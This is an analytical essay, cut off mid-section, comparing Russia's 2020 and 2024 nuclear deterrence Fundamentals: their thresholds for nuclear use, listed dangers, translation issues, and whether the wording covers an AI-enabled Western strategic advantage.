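# Russia's 2020 and 2024 nuclear doctrines and the question of an AI-enabled strategic advantage

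## Russia's published nuclear policy and the terms it uses

The Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence (the Fundamentals) are Russia's public statement of what its nuclear weapons are for and when it may use them. President Vladimir Putin approved the current edition by Executive Order No. 991 on 19 November 2024. It replaced the edition of 2 June 2020 (Decree 355), the first that Russia made public. Both are short, and the 2024 edition has 26 numbered paragraphs in four parts: general provisions, the essence of nuclear deterrence, the conditions under which Russia may use nuclear weapons, and the duties of state bodies.

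Neither edition mentions artificial intelligence. Does the wording still cover an AI-enabled advantage? Here, that term means a military or strategic lead that the United States or its allies have because of better AI, even if nobody has yet used that lead against Russia. And how closely does what the text permits match what Russian officials say about such a lead, and what Moscow would actually do about it?

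The titles and terms of these documents vary between English translations, so a difference in English wording does not prove that Russia changed the original text. The Russian Foreign Ministry's official English version of the current edition is titled *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). CNA, an American research organisation, titled its informal translation of the first edition *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), and finished it within two days of the decree. Other writers use "Basic Principles". The Russian phrase *voyennaya opasnost* can be translated as "military risk" or "military danger", according to the Russia Strategic Initiative's *Russian Military Doctrine Primer* (2022), a US government handbook. CNA notes that "in jeopardy" and "under threat" could both translate the same Russian expression.

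### A decree and a war plan

Paragraph 1 of the 2024 text describes it as a "strategic planning document" that reflects official views on deterrence. Paragraph 7 makes it binding on all federal authorities and on every other body involved in nuclear deterrence. It contains no promise to foreign governments, and paragraph 8 allows Moscow to adjust it as Russia's defence needs change. The president also keeps his discretion, since Russia "reserves the right" to use nuclear weapons (paragraph 18), the listed conditions only make their use possible (paragraph 19), and the decision is his (paragraph 20).

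A war plan, by contrast, assigns weapons to targets and sets out who fires what, in which order and on whose command. Paragraph 25 gives that work to the Ministry of Defence, acting through the General Staff, and Russia does not publish the result. The older military doctrines, which were broader statements of how Russia expects to fight and prevent wars, also leave planning to separate documents. The full text in Arms Control Today's *Russia's Military Doctrine* (2000) refers to planning directives for the use of the armed forces, and the doctrine that the Russian Federation (2014) adopted refers to a Defence Plan and to the orders of the Supreme Commander-in-Chief. According to the Russia Strategic Initiative, Russian military doctrine sets out high-level concepts, whereas Western armies use "doctrine" to mean volumes of prescriptive detail. The Security Council, which brings together the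 president's senior security officials, controls the drafting of the doctrine, the Chief of the General Staff contributes, and the president approves it.

The Fundamentals list no targets or warhead numbers. More surprisingly, they do not define "reliable" data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, although receiving such data has been one of the conditions for nuclear use since 2020. Sokov (2020), in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, asked what kind of warning would count as reliable, given that early-warning systems had produced false alarms in 1983 and 1995. Sokov, a former Russian Foreign Ministry official, could not answer the question from the text. The 2024 edition keeps the word without defining it.

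### The threshold from 2000 to 2024

Before 2020, outsiders had to rely on a few sentences in Russia's military doctrines to understand its nuclear policy. In every version since 2000, Russia has reserved the right to respond to nuclear, chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons. Its wording on conventional attacks, meaning those with other weapons, has changed.

Russia's 1997 national security concept allowed the first use of nuclear weapons only if the country's existence was at stake. The 2000 doctrine widened this to include responses to large-scale conventional aggression "in situations critical to the national security of the Russian Federation". NATO had bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, and Sokov reads the 2000 wording as a response to the fear that NATO might do the same to Russia over the war in Chechnya.

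The threshold for nuclear use went back up in 2010. *The New, 2010 Russian Military Doctrine* (Sokov, 2010) called the new criterion tighter because it required a threat to "the very existence" of the state. Few had expected this. In October 2009 Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of the Security Council, had told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the coming doctrine would assign nuclear weapons to local conflicts and, as Charnysh recounts, provide for pre-emptive nuclear strikes. RIA Novosti's *Russian president approves new military doctrine* (2010) still reported on the day of approval that the doctrine allowed preventive nuclear strikes, but the published text did not support this.

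On the same day, 5 February 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev signed a secret companion document on nuclear deterrence up to 2020, the direct predecessor of today's Fundamentals. According to an analysis from the Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, nobody could be sure what Russia's nuclear posture was without seeing the companion document, although it was unlikely to contradict the doctrine outright. The analysis also raised the possibility that the alarming leaks had been a ploy to make the final text look mild by comparison.

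Much the same happened in 2014, when remarks by a serving general led observers to expect a provision for preventive nuclear strikes. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) found no such provision in the published doctrine, and Dvorkin (2015) confirmed that the main conditions for nuclear use had not changed. In both cases, Russian officers or officials had discussed provisions that the government did not include in the doctrine it later published.

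Decree 355 ended the secrecy around Russia's nuclear deterrence policy in June 2020. *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy* (Bugos, 2020) reported that Russia had never before set out the policy in a single public document. Much of the content was familiar, and a commentary for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, likened its core to excerpts from earlier Russian documents. Sokov had little doubt that Moscow meant the decree as a reply to a Western debate about "escalate to de-escalate", the idea that Russia would use a few nuclear weapons to make the other side stop fighting a conventional war. He also noted that the threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack was still a threat to the state's existence, while paragraph 4 gave the policy's aim as protecting sovereignty and territorial integrity, which is closer to the language of 2000. The two differ because a state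 can lose territory and still exist. Sokov's example was an attempt to return Crimea to Ukraine by force.

In 2024 Russia moved that second formula into the threshold, which is now a "critical threat" to sovereignty and/or territorial integrity. Putin had previewed the change on 25 September 2024. Liang and Mutalov (2024) write in *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* that this followed a yearlong analysis by a cross-ministerial group.

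### Terms for nuclear use

Putin's preview was part of Russia's *declaratory policy*, meaning a state's public statements about when it would use nuclear weapons, as distinct from its secret war plans.

*First use* means using nuclear weapons before the adversary has used them. If Russia answered a conventional invasion with a nuclear strike, that would be first use, even though another country had started the war. The day after the 2020 text appeared, the Kremlin's spokesman Dmitry Peskov told reporters that Russia "can never and will never initiate" the use of nuclear weapons. Bugos reports that Marshall Billingslea, then the US special envoy for arms control, asked on Twitter where the new doctrine reflected this. It did not, because it reserved a right to answer conventional attack with nuclear weapons. Peskov may have meant only that Russia would not start a war.

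A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can absorb an enemy's first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage with its surviving weapons. The standard example is a missile submarine that stays hidden at sea during the attack and fires afterwards. Sokov wrote in 2020 that Russia's arsenal was not survivable enough for it to rely on a second strike, though he gave no figures. A government that shares his doubt has a reason to launch on warning, which means firing while the enemy's missiles are still in the air.

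A *counterforce* attack targets an adversary's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities, and can use nuclear or conventional weapons. In one scenario, which Sokov calls popular in Russia but far-fetched, American precision-guided conventional weapons destroy Russian missile silos, mobile launchers and command centres. If either side came to believe that such an attack would work, this would damage strategic stability, which in the narrow sense means that no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first.

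*Nuclear command and control* covers the people, sensors, links and procedures by which a state detects a nuclear attack and gives and carries out an order to use its own weapons. It includes the satellite that detects a launch, the officers who judge whether the signal is real, the president who decides how to respond and the line that carries his order to a missile crew. Part of this chain can be automatic. In the early 1980s, when American Pershing II missiles in West Germany threatened to cut Soviet decision time to minutes, the Soviet Union responded in part with Perimetr, a semi-automated system for launching its nuclear weapons.

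A *pre-emptive* attack is an attack on an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike, such as a raid on missiles that crews are preparing to fire. A *preventive* attack answers a danger that the attacker expects to grow later, such as the bombing of a laboratory that might produce a weapon in five years. The two require very different evidence, and Russian officials do not always distinguish between them. In November 2026 Medvedev, by then deputy chairman of the Security Council, published an article on nuclear weapons and international law. In the Russian extracts in Kommersant's *«Это должны в полной мере осознать все, кто сегодня играет с огнем»*, he conceded that the Fundamentals do not directly provide for preventive use. He then argued that mass non-nuclear air attacks liable to cause a catastrophe would make a pre-emptive (*uprezhdayushchiy*) strike a practical question, and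 restated this, "in other words", as a claim that the Fundamentals in effect allow a preventive (*preventivnyy*) one. *Medvedev cites grounds for Russia’s preemptive nuclear strike*, from the state news agency TASS, uses "preemptive" in both places, so its English readers cannot see the change of term.

### From risk to threat to aggression

Russian documents grade dangers by how close they are to war. The Fundamentals use these grades without defining them, so the definitions here come from the 2014 military doctrine. A *military risk* is a situation whose factors "can lead to a military threat under certain conditions". A *military threat* is a situation in which armed conflict is a real possibility and the other side is highly ready to use force. The last grade, *aggression*, is not among the doctrine's thirteen defined terms, but the paragraph on Russia's union with Belarus treats an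 armed attack on a member state, or any use of military force against it, as aggression.

Under the 2014 lists, a rival's deployment of a strategic missile defence system is a military risk. The situation becomes a military threat if the rival then mobilises its army and puts its government and command posts on a wartime footing, and it becomes aggression if the rival opens fire.

Paragraph 15 of the 2024 Fundamentals lists risks of this first kind, which can, in the official English, "evolve into military threats to the Russian Federation (threats of aggression)". Nuclear deterrence is meant to neutralise these risks. "Neutralise" is less violent than it sounds, since the 2014 doctrine assigns the task of neutralising risks and threats to political, diplomatic and other non-military means, and under paragraph 14 of the Fundamentals deterrence lasts only until the use of nuclear weapons begins.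 It is less clear what Russia would do if a risk did grow into a threat, and Bugos noted that the 2020 edition left this open.

Part III separately lists the grounds for use, the conditions under which Russia may use nuclear weapons. An adversary can fit a description in paragraph 15 for decades without giving Russia any of these grounds. For example, the first item in paragraph 15 is a potential adversary's mere possession of nuclear weapons that it could use against Russia, which has been true of the United States for as long as the Russian Federation has existed.

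The grades overlap at one point. In 2014, Russia listed the disruption of its strategic nuclear forces and missile-warning systems as a military threat. Since 2020, it has listed a similar act, an attack on critical sites that would disrupt a nuclear response, as a ground for using nuclear weapons.

### What a published doctrine can show

Russia publishes its doctrine to influence other governments. According to TASS, the Security Council's standing conference on nuclear deterrence normally meets in private, but in September 2024 the Kremlin made Putin's address public. Peskov then described the proposed changes as a signal to the West and a warning about the consequences of attacking Russia, as The Insider's *Putin’s press secretary* reported. In a 2026 article, Medvedev wrote that the doctrine serves largely as a signal and shows an adversary the likely consequences of crossing Russia's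 red lines.

Sokov follows the economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling in arguing that stating conditions plainly deters better, because vague conditions may lead an opponent to believe wrongly that it can act without a forceful response. He grants that some uncertainty can help. Paragraph 16c of the 2024 text makes it a principle to keep an adversary uncertain about the "scale, time, and place" of possible nuclear use, but does not include the conditions for use. Taken at its word, Russia means to be open about what could trigger a nuclear response and secretive about the response itself. In practice the conditions are vague as well, because they depend so heavily on undefined words such as "critical".

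Analysts can also study what Russia might do by looking beyond its published policy. In *Russia's Nuclear Deterrent and Its Weapons Procurement* (October 2026), Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, drew on weapons procurement, material limits and Russian doctrinal preferences, and found a likely shift towards a more offensive posture focused on early-strike options. Work like this can reveal preparations that a published text leaves out, but its findings are still inferences about the options Russia wants to have, and the president chooses among them.

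In the extracts from his article that Kommersant printed, Medvedev claims that once the conditions in paragraph 19 arise, the head of state is obliged, not just entitled, to use nuclear weapons. Nothing in paragraphs 18 to 20 supports this, and his own article contradicts it. By his account, Ukraine and its Western backers had already formally created such situations several times, yet Putin had not used nuclear weapons. Medvedev writes that the president weighs all the factors, including whether the response would be proportionate to the harm, and that the war has not yet made nuclear use a direct necessity.

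## What the 2020 and 2024 texts list as dangers and as grounds for nuclear use

Russia wrote the 2024 Fundamentals by editing the 2020 text and kept many sentences word for word, so comparing the two shows fairly precisely what changed. The grounds for nuclear use in Part III went from four to five, and Russia widened two of the original four. The dangers in Part II, which the official English version calls "military risks", went from six to ten. The table compares CNA's translation of the 2020 text with the Russian Foreign Ministry's English version of the 2024 text, with paragraph numbers in brackets.

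| Subject | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of nuclear weapons | "Exclusively" a means of deterrence (5) | A means of deterrence (5) |
| Dangers | Six (12) | Ten (15) |
| Adversary systems based in other countries | Russia takes account of missiles, drones, missile defences and warning systems (14) | No equivalent paragraph |
| Arms control | Compliance is a principle of deterrence (15a) | No equivalent |
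| Size of nuclear forces | "Minimally sufficient" (15f) | "Sufficient" (16e) |
| Ground: ballistic missiles | Reliable data on a launch against Russia or its allies (19a) | Same (19a) |
| Ground: weapons of mass destruction | Use against the territory of Russia or its allies (19b) | Also use against Russian forces or facilities abroad (19b) |
| Ground: disruption of the nuclear response | Adversary actions affecting critical state or military sites (19c) | Same (19c) |
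| Ground: conventional attack | Aggression against Russia that puts "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy (17, 19d) | Aggression against Russia or Belarus that creates a "critical threat" to sovereignty and/or territorial integrity (18, 19d) |
| Ground: massive air and space launch | None | Reliable data on the launch and on the crossing of Russia's border (19e) |

### The conventional-attack threshold

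Since 2024, Russia's doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that creates a critical threat to sovereignty "and (or)" territorial integrity, so a critical threat to territory alone can qualify. Grajewski (2024), in *Russia’s Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn’t a Blueprint for Weapons Use*, cites the Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops entered in August 2024. She writes that losing Kursk would not come close to threatening Russia's existence as a state, but that it could be a condition for nuclear use under the new wording.

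The text does not define how serious a threat must be to count as critical, or which territory counts. Yulia Savenko (2026), on the Russian news site Pronedra, points out that the decree has no numerical scale, such as a number of incidents or an amount of damage, and that a border violation alone does not show how Russia's leaders will judge the situation. Grajewski notes that the text leaves open whether the threshold covers the four Ukrainian provinces that Russia annexed in 2022, although Moscow claims elsewhere that they are Russian. Starchak (2024), in *Is Russia’s Nuclear Doctrine Worth the Paper It’s Written On?*, expects this vagueness to work against Russia, because it encourages Russia's opponents to test how many kilometres they can take before Moscow calls the threat critical.

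Grajewski also argues that "sovereignty" is an elastic word in Russian usage, covering regime stability, freedom from foreign political interference, economic autonomy and control of the country's information space. She concludes that Moscow can now present even economic sanctions as a possible trigger. Paragraph 19d would not support such a claim by Moscow, because it requires the threat to come from aggression "with the employment of conventional weapons". Under a broad definition of sovereignty, a conventional attack could threaten it in more ways, but sanctions without an attack would not meet the condition.

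Belarus gained more from the revision than Russia's other allies. The grounds on ballistic missiles and weapons of mass destruction cover unnamed "allies", but the ground on conventional attack, 19d, covers only Russia and Belarus, "as participants in the Union State". The 2014 Military Doctrine treats an armed attack on any member of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, Russia's alliance with several former Soviet states, as aggression against all of them. A conventional invasion of Kazakhstan, a member, would still not give Russia a ground for nuclear use under 19d.

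### Forces abroad and massive launches

In the 2020 text, 19b applied only to nuclear, chemical or biological attacks on the territory of Russia or an ally. The 2024 text also covers such attacks on Russian troops or facilities in other countries. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024), an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), suggests that the presence of Russian forces in Ukraine may explain the addition. A conventional strike on those forces does not meet the condition.

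Paragraph 19e is entirely new. It covers "reliable data" on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones, hypersonic craft and other aerial vehicles, and on their crossing of Russia's border. Russia already had a similar rule for ballistic missiles in 19a. That rule applies to missiles of any range, with any payload, as Konstantin Bogdanov pointed out in a Russian International Affairs Council collection of comments on the 2020 text by him, Topychkanov and other Russian experts. The vehicles in 19e need not carry nuclear weapons either, but they must cross the border, whereas for ballistic missiles data on the launch is enough.

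Read literally, 19e sets a lower bar than 19d because it does not require a critical threat to anything. The text sets no minimum number for a "massive" launch, so a few hundred cheap drones crossing the border in one night might qualify. PISM reads the clause more narrowly. Russian thinking about retaliation for missile launches has for years concerned a major attack on the nuclear arsenal and the country's leaders, and PISM interprets "massive" in that context. It also notes that Ukrainian drones had struck deep inside Russia without a nuclear response. Grajewski likewise connects the clause with Putin's long-standing worry about a strike that kills the leadership. Both are probably right about what the drafters had in mind, though the text itself does not contain that limit.

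### Actions against Russia's ability to respond

Paragraph 19c, which Russia left unchanged in 2024, is the ground for nuclear use most relevant to AI. It covers "actions by an adversary affecting elements of critically important state or military infrastructure" if losing that infrastructure would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The text gives no examples, but a command bunker, an early-warning radar or a communications line to missile crews would be obvious ones.

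Each of the other grounds specifies what the adversary uses: ballistic missiles in 19a, weapons of mass destruction in 19b, conventional weapons in 19d, and aircraft, missiles and drones in 19e. Paragraph 19c names no weapon and does not require a nuclear or conventional strike. An adversary who jams a link, sabotages a power supply or corrupts software could fall within it if the target is important enough. The action does not have to disable the target, because the word "disablement" describes the kind of target (one whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response), and the adversary only has to affect it.

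Some English translations obscure this. The Russian noun is *vozdeystviye*, which means an action or effect on something. Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), a US Naval War College translation printed with the Russian original, has "strike", which suggests explosives. Simon Saradzhyan's comparison of the two editions, on the Belfer Center's site, has "attack". The ministry's "actions" is closer, and so is "adversary actions affecting" in CNA's translation of the 2020 text. The clause did not change between 2020 and 2024, and Saradzhyan's table has identical wording for both years. But a reader who compared "attack" in one English version of the 2020 text with "actions" in the ministry's 2024 version might conclude that Moscow had widened it. The ministry's English is looser than the Russian in one place, where it has "elements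 of ... infrastructure" and the Russian has *obyekty*, meaning sites or facilities.

Russian specialists interpreted the clause differently from the start. In the 2020 collection, Andrey Baklitskiy and Alexander Yermakov took it to mean conventional attacks on nuclear forces and their command. Vitaly Kabernik thought it legitimised a response to sabotage, including cyber operations. Natalia Romashkina, who heads an information security department at a Moscow research institute, also thought the wording addressed a possible cyber attack, but added that Russian planning documents then set no specific conditions for responding to one. Alexey Stepanov complained that the clause was "worded as vaguely as possible". He could not tell what kind of attack Russia meant, how it would identify the attacker, or whether the clause covered all nuclear forces or only strategic ones.

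These experts did not speak for the government, but the reading that includes cyber attacks fits the wording better. If the drafters had wanted to cover only conventional strikes, they could have named conventional weapons, as they did in the next item.

The relation between 19c and paragraph 18 is less clear. In paragraph 18, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to weapons of mass destruction and in response to conventional aggression that creates a critical threat. A purely electronic attack on a command link is not obviously either of these. Paragraph 19c may be a separate condition that suffices by itself, or it may only describe circumstances in which the president may exercise the right in paragraph 18. The first reading seems more natural, because 19a also goes beyond paragraph 18 by allowing nuclear use on the basis of data about a launch, before anyone can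 know what the missiles carry.

Russia and the United States share the idea behind paragraph 19c. According to *How credible is Russia's evolving nuclear doctrine?*, an analysis from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), both would consider nuclear use if their nuclear forces or command facilities came under significant non-nuclear attack. Paragraph 19c has no word corresponding to "significant", but its requirement that the target be vital to a nuclear response sets a partly similar limit.

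### From six dangers to ten

Saradzhyan counts four dangers that Russia added in 2024: alliances whose expansion brings their military infrastructure to Russia's borders, attempts to isolate part of Russia's territory, attacks on environmentally hazardous facilities, and large military exercises near the border. Starchak links the item on isolated territory to Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave among NATO countries. None of the four has much to do with computing. The dangers closest to AI were already in the 2020 list, and Russia reworded several of them.

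Missile defence appears twice in paragraph 15, among the weapons in item (b) and among the space systems in item (d). Kabernik noted about the 2020 list that missile defences are essentially defensive, and he took their inclusion as a sign that Russia was no longer sure its classic delivery systems would survive and get through.

Item (b) also lists precision non-nuclear weapons and hypersonic weapons. The 2020 text lists their deployment by a hostile state as a danger. The 2024 text changes this to "possession and deployment", which moves the danger to an earlier stage, since a rival can possess such weapons for years before placing them near Russia.

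CNA's translation of the 2020 text lists "unmanned combat aerial vehicles". The 2024 item covers combat drones "of various basing modes", and its Russian original has no word for "aerial", so armed drones at sea or on the ground also fit the description. The item does not distinguish between drones that a pilot steers by radio and drones that pick their own targets.

The 2024 text adds anti-satellite weapons to item (d). Grajewski finds the addition interesting because Washington had been alarmed about a possible Russian nuclear-capable anti-satellite weapon, while Moscow complained about American programmes. In the Russian text, "in space" comes before the whole list, so the item concerns anti-satellite weapons placed in orbit. The ministry's English translation puts "in space" at the end, so a reader could easily take the item to include missiles fired at satellites from the ground. If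 someone used such a weapon against Russia's early-warning satellites, the relevant provision would be 19c, which is not limited to sites on Russian soil.

The 2024 edition also omits paragraph 14 of the 2020 edition, in which Russia undertook to take account of certain systems that an adversary deploys in other countries, including systems that warn of a nuclear missile attack. It does not mention an adversary's warning sensors anywhere.

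Each danger in the 2024 list is a kind of weapon or force, the spread of one, or an action by a rival. The list does not include a rival's strategic advantage in itself. Russia's 2014 military doctrine comes closer to that idea because it gives Russia the task of resisting attempts by other states "to achieve military superiority", but it ties superiority to particular means: strategic missile defence, weapons in space and strategic non-nuclear precision weapons.

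### Why a danger is not a ground for use

Press reports and specialists have treated the two lists as one. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that the document identified the deployment of missile defences, precision weapons and drones "as grounds for potential nuclear retaliation". Starchak writes that Russia had broadened the list of threats "that could trigger a nuclear response", and Grajewski describes the list similarly. If they were right, Russia would already have grounds to use nuclear weapons against any rival with good enough drones.

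Drones appear in both lists. Paragraph 15b lists a potential adversary possessing or deploying them as a danger, while 19e makes it a ground for nuclear use that they have taken off in a massive launch and are crossing the border. Similarly, possession of weapons of mass destruction is a danger in 15a, and their use is a ground in 19b. The dangers in paragraph 15 mostly come from a "potential adversary", while 19b and 19c refer simply to an "adversary".

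Dmitry Stefanovich, in the collection by Bogdanov and colleagues, explained that Russia means to deter the risks on the first list by having nuclear weapons, not by using them. Yermakov thought that the 2020 list was also an appeal to Russia's neighbours to consider which American weapons on their soil made them safer and which, such as medium-range missiles, did not. On this view, a state that appears in paragraph 15 should expect Russia to aim missiles at it, though this is far short of an attack.

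The 2024 additions blur the line between dangers and grounds for nuclear use a little. Paragraph 15h lists as a danger "actions ... aimed at" destroying a nuclear power station, though an attack that did so would be more than a circumstance that might grow into a threat of aggression. A blockade of Kaliningrad would come under 15g and might well involve force. Neither event would be a ground for nuclear use merely because Russia listed it as a danger. Russia would still have to show that the event met one of the conditions in paragraph 19, most likely 19d, which requires both the use of conventional weapons and a critical threat.

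### Information technology in the other doctrines

Neither edition of the Fundamentals names artificial intelligence, computing or cyber operations. The word "information" refers only to Russia's own information measures and policy or to data on a launch.

Russian military doctrine already had terms for digital and autonomous technologies before 2020. The 2014 Military Doctrine describes military risks as shifting to the "information space". Its external risks include the use of information and communication technologies for military-political purposes, in breach of international law, against the sovereignty, political independence or territorial integrity of states. Dvorkin observed that this could mean anything from flash mobs organised on social media, as in the Arab Spring, to cyber attacks. The internal risks include efforts to disrupt the country's information infrastructure. The doctrine's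 description of modern warfare also mentions information and control systems, robotic weapons, autonomous marine vehicles and networked, computerised command.

The 2014 doctrine and paragraph 18 of the 2024 Fundamentals both cover sovereignty and territorial integrity, but they attach very different consequences to endangering them. In the 2014 doctrine, digital action against a state's sovereignty is a military risk, the lowest grade. It becomes a military threat only when it hits something vital, such as military command or the strategic nuclear forces. In the 2024 text, conventional aggression that critically threatens sovereignty is a ground for nuclear use.

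Information technology has a larger place in the 2021 National Security Strategy, which covers subjects from the birth rate to defence. The Kremlin's *On the National Security Strategy of the Russian Federation* (2021), in an English translation, describes space and the information space as new spheres of warfare that states are actively exploring. Information security is one of its nine national priorities, but was not a separate item in the 2015 strategy's list, according to an analysis from the NATO Defense College. The 2021 strategy also counts the ability to provide "technological leadership" among the main factors that will determine Russia's position in the world, though none of these passages links technology to nuclear use.

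One could infer that the 2024 drafters left digital threats out of the nuclear policy on purpose, since they added four new dangers without using the ready-made language in two higher-profile documents. But they may also have thought that 19c already covered the one digital attack that mattered to them, and a general word like *vozdeystviye* has the advantage of not needing an update when the technology changes.

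### What Russia deleted

In paragraph 5 of the 2020 text, Russia regarded nuclear weapons "exclusively" as a means of deterrence. Elena Chernenko of the newspaper Kommersant noticed, as Saradzhyan reports, that the 2024 text drops the word "exclusively". Starchak takes the deletion as a hint that Russia could use nuclear weapons on the battlefield. One deleted word is weak evidence for that, since the same sentence still describes nuclear use as "an extreme and compelled measure", and CNA's translators noted that the Russian phrase implies an absence of choice. The word had also fitted awkwardly with paragraph 4, under which the policy serves, once a war has begun, to end it on terms acceptable to Russia. Yermakov had regretted that sentence in 2020 because Western critics would read it as a plan to win wars by nuclear escalation, but Russia kept it in 2024.

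The first principle of deterrence in the 2020 text was compliance with arms control obligations. The 2024 list omits it, and the paragraph on the policy's legal basis now refers to Russia's international treaties without mentioning arms control. Starchak concludes that Russia could in theory stockpile warheads and missiles or test nuclear weapons in the name of deterrence. The deletion did not release Russia from any treaty in force, since a decree cannot do that, but Russia now has fewer arms control obligations. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in early 2026 (Delaryd, 2026, *Rysk kärnvapendoktrin vid ett vägskäl*, summarizing a report by Ian Anthony of the Swedish Defence Research Agency).

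Russia also removed "minimally" from the principle that it keeps its nuclear forces at a "minimally sufficient" level. The change permits a larger arsenal without requiring one. Russia also made deterrence adaptable to "military risks and threats", where CNA's version of the 2020 text has only threats. This lets planners adjust Russia's nuclear posture in response to a listed danger before it becomes a threat. Such an adjustment is a more realistic response to a rival's technological lead than a nuclear strike, because Russia can deploy more missiles or put more of them on alert without meeting any of the grounds for nuclear use.

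### How far the threshold fell

Most analysts who compared the texts in November 2024 agreed that Russia had lowered its declared threshold. Grajewski and Starchak both wrote that it had done so significantly. Yevgeny Buzhinsky, a Russian lieutenant general who chairs the council of the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, told Kommersant the same. According to an analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, the Kremlin lowered the threshold to frighten Ukraine's Western partners. Kimball (2024), in *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, wrote only that the document "appears to lower" it.

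Kimball contrasts the Russian text with the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances" to defend the vital interests of the United States, its allies and partners. But "vital interests" is no easier to define than "critical threat", and Saradzhyan considers the American posture considerably vaguer than the Russian one.

A more serious objection is that the 2024 threshold may not be new. The Jamestown Foundation finds that its wording mirrors the 2000 doctrine, which referred to situations "critical to the national security" of Russia. Grajewski thinks it quite possible that the secret policy documents of 1999 and 2010 also contained language close to that of 2024. She cites a source in the Security Council who said that the main condition in the 2010 document was a threatened loss of sovereignty and territorial integrity. If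 the source was right, Russia tightened the threshold in 2010 only in its published doctrine, and in 2024 it published the threshold its officials had been using all along. Nobody outside the Russian government can check this while the documents remain secret. The 2000 wording was also narrower in one respect, since it applied to "large-scale" aggression, while the 2024 text sets no minimum scale.

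Russian behaviour gives the objection some support. Saradzhyan says the Russian military rehearsed nuclear responses to threats against Russia's territory in wargames years before the published policy allowed such responses. He also cites reports that Putin considered using nuclear weapons against the Ukrainian counteroffensive in the second half of 2022, when, by one account, US intelligence put the chance at 50 per cent. Neither the 2014 doctrine nor the 2020 Fundamentals provided for nuclear use in that situation. After the 2022 invasion, Putin and his senior officials claimed at least eleven times that a threat to Russia's territorial integrity could lead to nuclear use, and at least twelve times that a threat to its sovereignty could. Saradzhyan thinks they were preparing the ground for the new wording.

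Other analysts doubt that the wording matters much. William Alberque, a former arms control specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, said the doctrine means that Russia will use nuclear weapons whenever its president decides to. Sam Greene of King's College London called the 2024 text a relatively minor revision, and the White House said it had seen no change in Russia's nuclear posture. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, took a middle position, telling The Moscow Times that the change was "not totally inconsequential", since Russia now claims a right to a nuclear response in more situations, but that it had "no automatic effect".

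Podvig's view fits the evidence best. Russia did lower its publicly declared threshold, and the Kursk example shows a case that meets the new threshold but not the old one. This does not mean that nuclear use became more likely. PISM saw no increased danger of it in the war in Ukraine, the Harvard professor Matthew Bunn thought that the short-term probability had not risen, and CISAC's *ATACMS, Storm Shadow and Nuclear Risk* found that the Kremlin still had reasons not to escalate that far. Starchak and Buzhinsky think the threshold fell a long way, but both doubt that the West will believe it. Starchak argues that the lower Russia sets its threshold, the harder it becomes to persuade anyone that the threshold exists.

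The new Fundamentals also did not match the 2014 Military Doctrine, which still had the phrase about the state's "very existence" when Putin signed them. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, had recently indicated that the doctrine ranks above the Fundamentals, and Saradzhyan concluded that Russia would have to update or replace the doctrine.

According to Delaryd, recent statements by Russian leaders suggest that they may consider nuclear use in more scenarios than before, and the war has blurred the old Russian distinction between local, regional and large-scale wars. That distinction used to give outsiders some guidance, because Russia expected to win a local war without nuclear weapons but left open their use in a regional war against NATO states. Anthony expects Moscow to use speeches, military exercises and published official documents to keep others unsure of when it would use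 nuclear weapons.

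## Attacks backed by a nuclear state: the clause and its record since 2024

Three paragraphs in Part II of the 2024 Fundamentals cover which states Russia would hold responsible for an attack. Paragraph 9 describes the states at which Russia aims its nuclear deterrence. Under paragraph 10, Russia would hold an entire alliance responsible for an attack by any of its members. Under paragraph 11, the joint-attack clause, it would also hold a nuclear state responsible for an attack by a non-nuclear state which that nuclear state supports.

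### Hosts and alliances

The first sentence of paragraph 9 covers states and alliances that regard Russia as a potential adversary and have either weapons of mass destruction or significant conventional forces. The second sentence, which Russia added in 2024, covers states that provide the land, airspace or sea they control, "and resources", for preparing and carrying out aggression against Russia. A country with hardly any army of its own would fall outside the first sentence, but the second would cover it if it let another country's bombers use its airfields to attack Russia.

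The Russian text, which the Russia Maritime Studies Institute prints beside its translation, joins "resources" to the rest of the list with "and". On a strict reading, a state must provide a place as well as resources, so a state that sent only money or satellite images would not qualify. On a looser reading, any item on the list is enough. The text does not define "resources".

Under paragraph 12, deterrence means making a potential adversary understand that retaliation for aggression is inevitable. Paragraph 9 extends this warning to host countries, but that does not by itself make them targets for a nuclear strike.

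Under paragraph 10, aggression by any member of a military alliance against Russia or its allies counts as aggression by the whole alliance. This is roughly the reverse of NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Article 5 lets each ally decide what help to give, but paragraph 10 makes no exception for an ally that objected to the attack or knew nothing about it. For example, if Estonia shelled a Russian border post on its own initiative, Portugal would also count as an aggressor.

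Under paragraph 11, Russia regards aggression against it or its allies by any non-nuclear state "with the participation or support of a ..." as a joint attack by both states. This covers attacks by Ukraine made with such support. Paragraph 10 could not be used to hold NATO responsible for Ukraine's attacks, because Ukraine is not a member.

How the clause applies depends on what Moscow calls aggression, another word the Fundamentals leave undefined. Russian officials apply it to Ukrainian strikes, although Ukraine is defending itself against a Russian invasion. In comments the Belfer Center published when the decree appeared, Ivan Arreguín-Toft pointed out that Russia also decides for itself where its territory ends, and now claims Crimea and the Donbas. If Ukraine tried to retake its own land with American weapons, Moscow could therefore consider it a joint attack on Russia.

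### Why a joint attack is not a ground for use

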